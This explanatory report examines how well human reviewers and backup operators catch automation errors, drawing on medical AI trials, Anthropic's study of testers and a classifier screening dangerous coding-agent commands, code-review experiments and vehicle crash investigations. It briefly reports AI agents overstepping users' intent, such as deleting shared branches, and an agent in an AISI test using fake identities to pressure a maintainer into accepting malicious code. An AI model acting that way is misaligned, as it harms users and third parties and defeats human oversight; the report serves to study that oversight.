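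Researchers can also measure attention. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who used an automated aid to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than those who noticed it. In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey studied people using an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look at to verify each diagnosis, so they could count the checks that participants skipped. Participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped more checks than those who did not.

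These studies largely overcome the criticism that nobody could measure complacency or refute claims of it. Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies to many real jobs, where nobody has worked out how often an operator ought to check. Reduced checking also doesn't explain every mistake. Some people look at the reading that contradicts the machine and still follow its advice, so recording where they look would not reveal the problem.

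Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The claim about training may be too strong, since participants in the life-support study who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), occasionally returning the task to the operator also improved monitoring.

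The best schedule of checks also depends on whose interests are counted. A driver who looks away from the road in a partially automated car gains a few seconds to read a message, but a pedestrian shares the risk, so the best schedule for the driver has fewer checks than the best one for everyone on the road. An employer who pays reviewers per completed case creates the same conflict, because careful checks reduce the reviewer's earnings, while missed errors mostly harm the customer.

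## How often do reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Nobody knows how often reviewers approve an AI system's mistakes in ordinary work, because the errors they miss usually leave no record. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, after seeing a category that they believed a new AI system had suggested. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

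| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may understate how often radiologists caught the mistake, because a radiologist could reject the wrong category and then choose another wrong one. The difference between the columns includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from incorrect ones.

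Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Radiologists might check more carefully for a real patient, but they might catch an even smaller share of a better system's errors, because people tend to miss targets that seldom appear.

Dratsch's radiologists mostly made commission errors, by following wrong advice. In 2026, Taib and colleagues studied omission errors by having ten readers from the NHS breast screening service examine 60 mammograms with and without an AI system's prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have missed cancers they could have found themselves because the AI had not marked them. The study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many cases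 that the AI got wrong.

A reviewer who is poor at catching an AI system's errors can still do better with the system than without it. Suppose the system misses one cancer in ten, and a radiologist's detection rate on those cancers falls from 71% to 39% because the system didn't flag them. This lowers her overall detection rate by 3.2 percentage points, but the system more than makes up for it if it raises her detection rate on the other 90% of cancers by more than 3.6 points.

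Something like this may have happened in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They also did 44% less reading. Cancers found between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI support. MASAI compared the two screening methods as a whole, so it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors.

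### Doctors with faulty advice from a chatbot

A radiologist can check an AI system's mark on an image by looking at that part again, but a chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

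The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the faulty ones scored 73.3%. The correct diagnosis was at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for the top diagnosis.

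These averages probably understate the effect of faulty recommendations, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's share of correct first diagnoses on the other three would have been about 62%. Some doctors also never saw the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all.

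Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that it was useless. The trial also had no group working without AI. Doctors given some faulty recommendations did worse than doctors given good ones, but three of their six recommendations were sound, so they might still have done as well as they would have on their own.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may be misled in the same way. An experiment that Susanne Gaube and colleagues published in 2021 supports them. The same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

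The objection is a good reason not to treat these results as evidence that people are especially prone to trusting machines. But the results are still a concern for a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a chatbot's errors, because the doctors have to catch those errors whatever makes them persuasive. A fault in a widely used model can also reach patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's wrong idea reaches only a few.

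Doctors also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, though the trial did not test either explanation. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate at which the reviewer rejects good output.

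### One dangerous command

Someone who uses a coding agent may have to make dozens of decisions in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic later added auto mode, which instead has these actions checked by a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts them into safe and dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a study comparing this automated check with people.

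A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

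The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

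Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5% (95% confidence interval 2–11%). This is the important number for a company that already has the check and is deciding whether to keep a human reviewer as well. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

If the commands that fooled the check were no harder for people than the others, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so people and the check probably found some of the same commands difficult. When two safeguards tend to miss the same things, they catch less together than their separate catch rates suggest.

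The table can't show how people would behave if they knew the check was there. They might become complacent and catch even less of what it misses, or they might read more carefully if the check handled routine commands and they saw only a few prompts a day.

#### How much was fatigue?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue and is proportionally much larger than the decline in Mackworth's clock test.

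But fatigue explains few of the misses. If the testers had caught 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and still approved 874. Mackworth's participants started out attentive and got worse, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. The misses may have had other causes that rest would do little to fix. Some testers may have approved the command without reading it so they could get on with their task, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do.

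The decline may have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, not the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. After 50 harmless prompts, testers also have some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and signal detection theory predicts that they will then need stronger evidence to stop a command.

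#### Does the result hold outside the test?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment. Small choices in the analysis can't explain the difference between 13.6% and 89%, but the company also chose the task and the dangerous commands.

The catch rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Testers had nothing to lose from a bad approval because they were not working on their own code. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of her own work. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a programmer who has used an agent for a year has approved far more harmless prompts than any tester saw.

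Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

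A more basic problem with the experiment is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does report false alarms for an earlier version of the check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

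The two stages of the earlier check show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A quick filter missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered whatever the filter had flagged, which removed nearly all the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A check with the catch rate from the 2026 study and the false alarm rate from the earlier version would stop about 9 of the dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in five would be correct. A person who saw that many false alarms could start ignoring the warnings. False alarms matter less in auto mode, because the agent usually tries another approach.

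With only 52 actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody ever noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The 2026 study does not contradict this, since it measured ordinary testers who were busy with something else. But it suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume its own staff review every action carefully.

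### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't show how many unsafe commands they catch, though it is often cited as a sign that they aren't reading the prompts. If 999 in 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands, and someone who rejects 3% will reject many safe ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them for approval, compared with 3% of prompts. The same users evidently can push back, so a general habit of agreeing with the agent does not explain why they approve 97% of prompts. Plans describe the work in terms users care about and come up far less often than prompts. They are also more a matter of taste. A user may reject a sensible plan because she wants the feature built another way, and that does not show whether she would notice a dangerous one.

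Reviewers who approve plans instead of commands could therefore save attention, but they would miss some mistakes in the commands. Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan to remove old branches would have looked fine, because the risk came from which branches the agent chose.

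Many users bypass the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands are equally common with checks on or off, and people catch 13.6% of them when checks are on, the overall catch rate is about 10%.

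### Code that passes its tests

A programmer who lets an agent run without interruption still has to judge the finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the tests.

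One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should cancel out. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and change the code, question the agent and try their own examples.

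Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. That is almost three times the human catch rate in Anthropic's study, even though the defects were subtler than a clearly dangerous command. But in this study, participants' whole task was to deliver correct code, and they could spend several minutes on it. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 1 of 12.

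#### Where the checking went wrong

Participants were rarely careless in the usual sense. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at checking got.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant checked a specific risk in the requirements | 40 | 56% |
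| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

In two further cases, participants fixed the defect without such a targeted check. Most failures occurred at the first step, when participants had to think of what might be wrong. In 23 cases, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was correct. More of these checks would have helped little, because the supplied example worked.

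Participants also failed in about one case in eight at each later stage, so even someone who always knew what to test would have fixed only about two-thirds of the defects. Five times, for example, a participant produced output that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant.

Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An agent lets beginners produce code they could not have written themselves, but they may also be the least able to check it.

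#### Confidence and time

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. An employer who asked reviewers to flag the cases they felt unsure about would therefore seldom hear about the defects those reviewers had missed.

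Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings overall had not necessarily checked more than the others, so an employer can't use the ratings to identify thorough reviewers.

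Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Extra time probably helps, but participants who found a defect also had to correct the code and test it again. Requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes on each task would not necessarily lead them to catch the defects they missed.

Performance improved after the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but they had also had more practice. One participant said the results made them suspect that the tasks contained traps, which people seldom have reason to suspect in ordinary work.

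#### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, some regular users of AI said that an obvious mistake, in one case a citation to an article that did not exist, had made them start checking again. The experiment could test how long this lasts, because the gap between a visible failure and the next silent defect varied between participants. When the defect came immediately after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

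This is only tentative evidence that one success is enough to restore complacency, because the 9% comes from six people. If two more of their attempts had succeeded, the figure would have been 27%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and although the difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this, they call the result suggestive.

Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that half of the experiment fixed about four in ten silent defects. If a failure raised attention only temporarily, performance should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9%. Across both groups, people did about as well after a visible failure as before one. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that people check less after a success, but weak evidence that a failure makes them better at catching the next defect.

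Review did succeed in a 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent under test used fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

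## What do crashes show about backup operators?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A backup operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents without assigning legal blame, could use video of the operator and a log of the software's calculations to work out what each was doing in the seconds before the crash.

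### The Tempe crash

The times in this table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
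| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it often treated her as a stationary object while she was walking steadily across the road.

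Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

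About 19 minutes earlier, the software had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a prompt, but if she had taken three seconds again, even an alert at the start of the pause would have come too late.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

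#### Where the operator was looking

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash, when nothing went wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. She therefore had plenty of the safe experience that leads people to relax.

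The operator's video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. Her lawyers later maintained that she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another phone.

#### The missing safeguards

Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not set up to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a test track with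 a dummy, and the standard Volvo also stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems and left Volvo's braking on.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second recorded unusual events on a laptop and could have spotted a hazard or objected if a colleague used a phone. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, but that person occasionally had to look away from the road to record events on a tablet.

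Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award in late 2017.

#### Cause and blame

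The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too few measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

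Only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a crash and so protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force to protect the people inside. Green similarly charges that agencies use human review to shift blame onto low-level staff. But nobody made the Tempe operator look away for so long, so she can deserve some blame even if her employer should have expected operators to become distracted. Punishing her may deter others from using their phones, but it doesn't restore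 a second operator or the emergency braking.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The Tempe crash involved a prototype and a paid employee. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has studied Tesla owners who use Autopilot, a much larger group of backup operators. It opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes, many of them into stopped emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. The agency excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

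For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Among drivers whose response was known, 82% braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. Most of these drivers had more time than the Uber operator would have had if she had been watching.

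At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention mainly through the steering wheel. Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's earlier finding that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still failed to act. Having hands on the wheel can speed up a response, but only if the driver notices the danger.

In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, by turning the wheel slightly, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these cases, the crash followed within five seconds. A driver in this position may be willing to take over but not know that she already has. NHTSA noted that other manufacturers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched off. The agency thought this could discourage people from taking part in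 the driving.

#### Did the recall work?

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that added checks on the driver's attention. According to wording quoted by Teslarati, the update could eventually suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

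The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because nobody would expect it to prevent every crash and the number of miles driven is not given. The test of the warnings is stronger evidence, though it covers only one condition. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99% of the recalled cars had received the update by the end of 2025, but that figure does not measure whether the update made drivers more attentive.

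### Two Ford crashes

Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, so it relies on a camera to check where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in separate crashes, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) shows how the camera could record the driver as attentive in both crashes.

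In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for only one second in total, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent the rest of the time looking at the screen, for no more than 1.6 seconds at a stretch. The system warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he looked back at the road only briefly.

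In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The camera recorded her looking towards the windscreen, but a photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also found that alcohol had impaired her, so this crash is weaker evidence about automation. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial on a charge of homicide while driving under the influence.

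Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and brake unnecessarily. Uber had suppressed emergency braking for much the same reason. Both companies reduced false alarms by relying on the human to deal with hazards that the automation would ignore or handle late. The Ford manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit, so a driver who read it carefully could still expect the car to slow down.

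Some robotaxi companies also rely on employees as backup operators. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla filed crash reports with NHTSA that year but withheld its descriptions of what happened as confidential, so outsiders could not tell from the reports whether the monitor had seen a problem, tried to stop the car or made any difference.

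### A ship 17 miles off course

The backup operators in these cars had seconds to respond, but the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995, had more than a day.

Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or currents. The unit gave a brief alarm and displayed small letters to show the change, but no officer noticed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, but nobody was hurt.

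The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same GPS unit that was guiding the autopilot, so the chart and the autopilot always agreed. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour. A separate radio navigation system would have revealed the error, but the officers treated that system as a spare in case the GPS failed.

The officers also misread evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one. The next officer on watch did not see the following buoy, but told the captain that he had. Lookouts later reported lights and pale water that did not fit the ship's supposed position.

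In 1997, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, as well as the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. Checking the ship's position against the same GPS unit more often would not have helped. An overseer needs a source of information unaffected by the machine's fault, and a reason to use it before anything seems wrong.

### How ordinary drivers behave

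Crash investigators study people whose supervision failed. To find out whether other drivers behave differently, researchers have put cameras in ordinary drivers' cars.

In a study published in 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts only the speed, and ten drove a Volvo that could also steer. After a month of using the steering system, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The ratios are uncertain because each group had only ten people, but the drivers became less engaged even though they knew the researchers were filming them.

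Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT studied where Tesla owners looked just before and after they switched Autopilot off. In a 2021 paper, they reported that drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, when they were driving manually. The drivers did not compensate with longer looks ahead.

Another MIT team, Lex Fridman and colleagues, reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2019. They examined thousands of occasions when 21 Tesla owners took over from Autopilot, many in difficult situations, and concluded that the drivers had stayed alert enough to handle them. The drivers may have learned where the software performed poorly, or they may have had to intervene so often that they kept paying attention. More reliable software would give them fewer reminders to do so.

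These results are compatible with the crashes that NHTSA investigated, because drivers can cope well in a small study even if a large fleet would have many crashes. If a group of drivers handled 5,000 difficult moments without a crash, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, by the rule of three. If each of the 2 million recalled Teslas needed its driver to step in once a week, that rate would produce about 1,200 failures a week.

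### What crash reports leave out

A good investigation can establish the order of events and identify safeguards that might have changed the outcome, but it cannot show how often backup operators prevent crashes. If two companies have each had 10 crashes in which the operator failed to act, investigators have the same number of crashes to study at each. But if operators had needed to intervene 20 times at one company and 10,000 times at the other, they prevented 50% of crashes at the first and 99.9% at the second.

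Crash records can leave out an operator's successful rescues. Before the Tempe crash, Uber listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars under automated control. In one, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the operator had avoided the parked car too, the rescue would probably not have been listed. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report when their operators took over. But companies interpreted the rule differently, and a takeover does not prove that a crash would otherwise have followed.

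Even serious crashes can go unrecorded. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash from an NTSB inquiry. The crash data Tesla receives automatically comes mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

It is also hard to say how much distraction matters without a comparison group. Suppose 80% of drivers who crashed had been looking away. If other drivers in similar conditions also looked away 80% of the time, looking away would not be associated with crashing. If they looked away only 30% of the time, it would be associated with about nine times the odds of a crash ((0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.3/0.7) ≈ 9.3). Crash reports can supply the percentage for drivers who crashed, but the percentage for other drivers has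 to come from studies of ordinary driving.

#### Judging operators after the event

Knowing how a case ended makes the ending seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. People who were told that the British had won, but were asked to judge from the description alone, gave it 57%.

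The same bias can make a hazard seem more obvious than it was. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the Uber car towards a colleague standing at the roadside with a bicycle, and reported seeing the colleague from 637 feet away, or about 10 seconds at the car's speed before the crash. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB instead estimated when a driver leaving the curve would normally start looking along the straight road, which reduced the distance to 243 feet.

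NHTSA's table also records when a hazard came into view, and an attentive driver might take longer to recognise it as one. In San Antonio, the stopped car was in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. But the NTSB noted that drivers do not expect a stopped car on a quiet highway at night, and that it is hard to tell from far away that a car is not moving. It cited an experiment in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

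People also judge the same conduct more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of medical cases. For each case, some reviewers read a version in which the patient's injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

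Employers can avoid this bias by reviewing recordings of trips on which nothing went wrong. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from the Tempe operator's last trip, while the car was moving, would on average have found her looking down in three or four of them. If her earlier trips were similar, Uber could have discovered the problem before the crash.

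## Why is the human error rate a poor baseline for designing automation?

Even an accurate human error rate would be a poor guide to dividing a task between a person and a machine. Supporters of automated driving often claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, which would suggest that a machine without human weaknesses could prevent almost all of them and that designers should take as much of the driving as possible away from people. But the figure comes from a survey that did not measure what causes crashes.

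### Where the 94% comes from

From 2005 to 2007, NHTSA investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample meant to represent about 2.2 million. Researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, a vehicle in 2% and the environment, such as ice or glare, in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

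The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes a badly signed bend too fast and slides off the road. A researcher might record the driver's speed as the critical reason, although better tyres or a clearer sign could also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The survey also focused on drivers, and nobody inspected the vehicles in detail. Investigators could see a bald tyre but might miss a fault inside the brakes, so the share of crashes attributed to vehicle faults may be too low.

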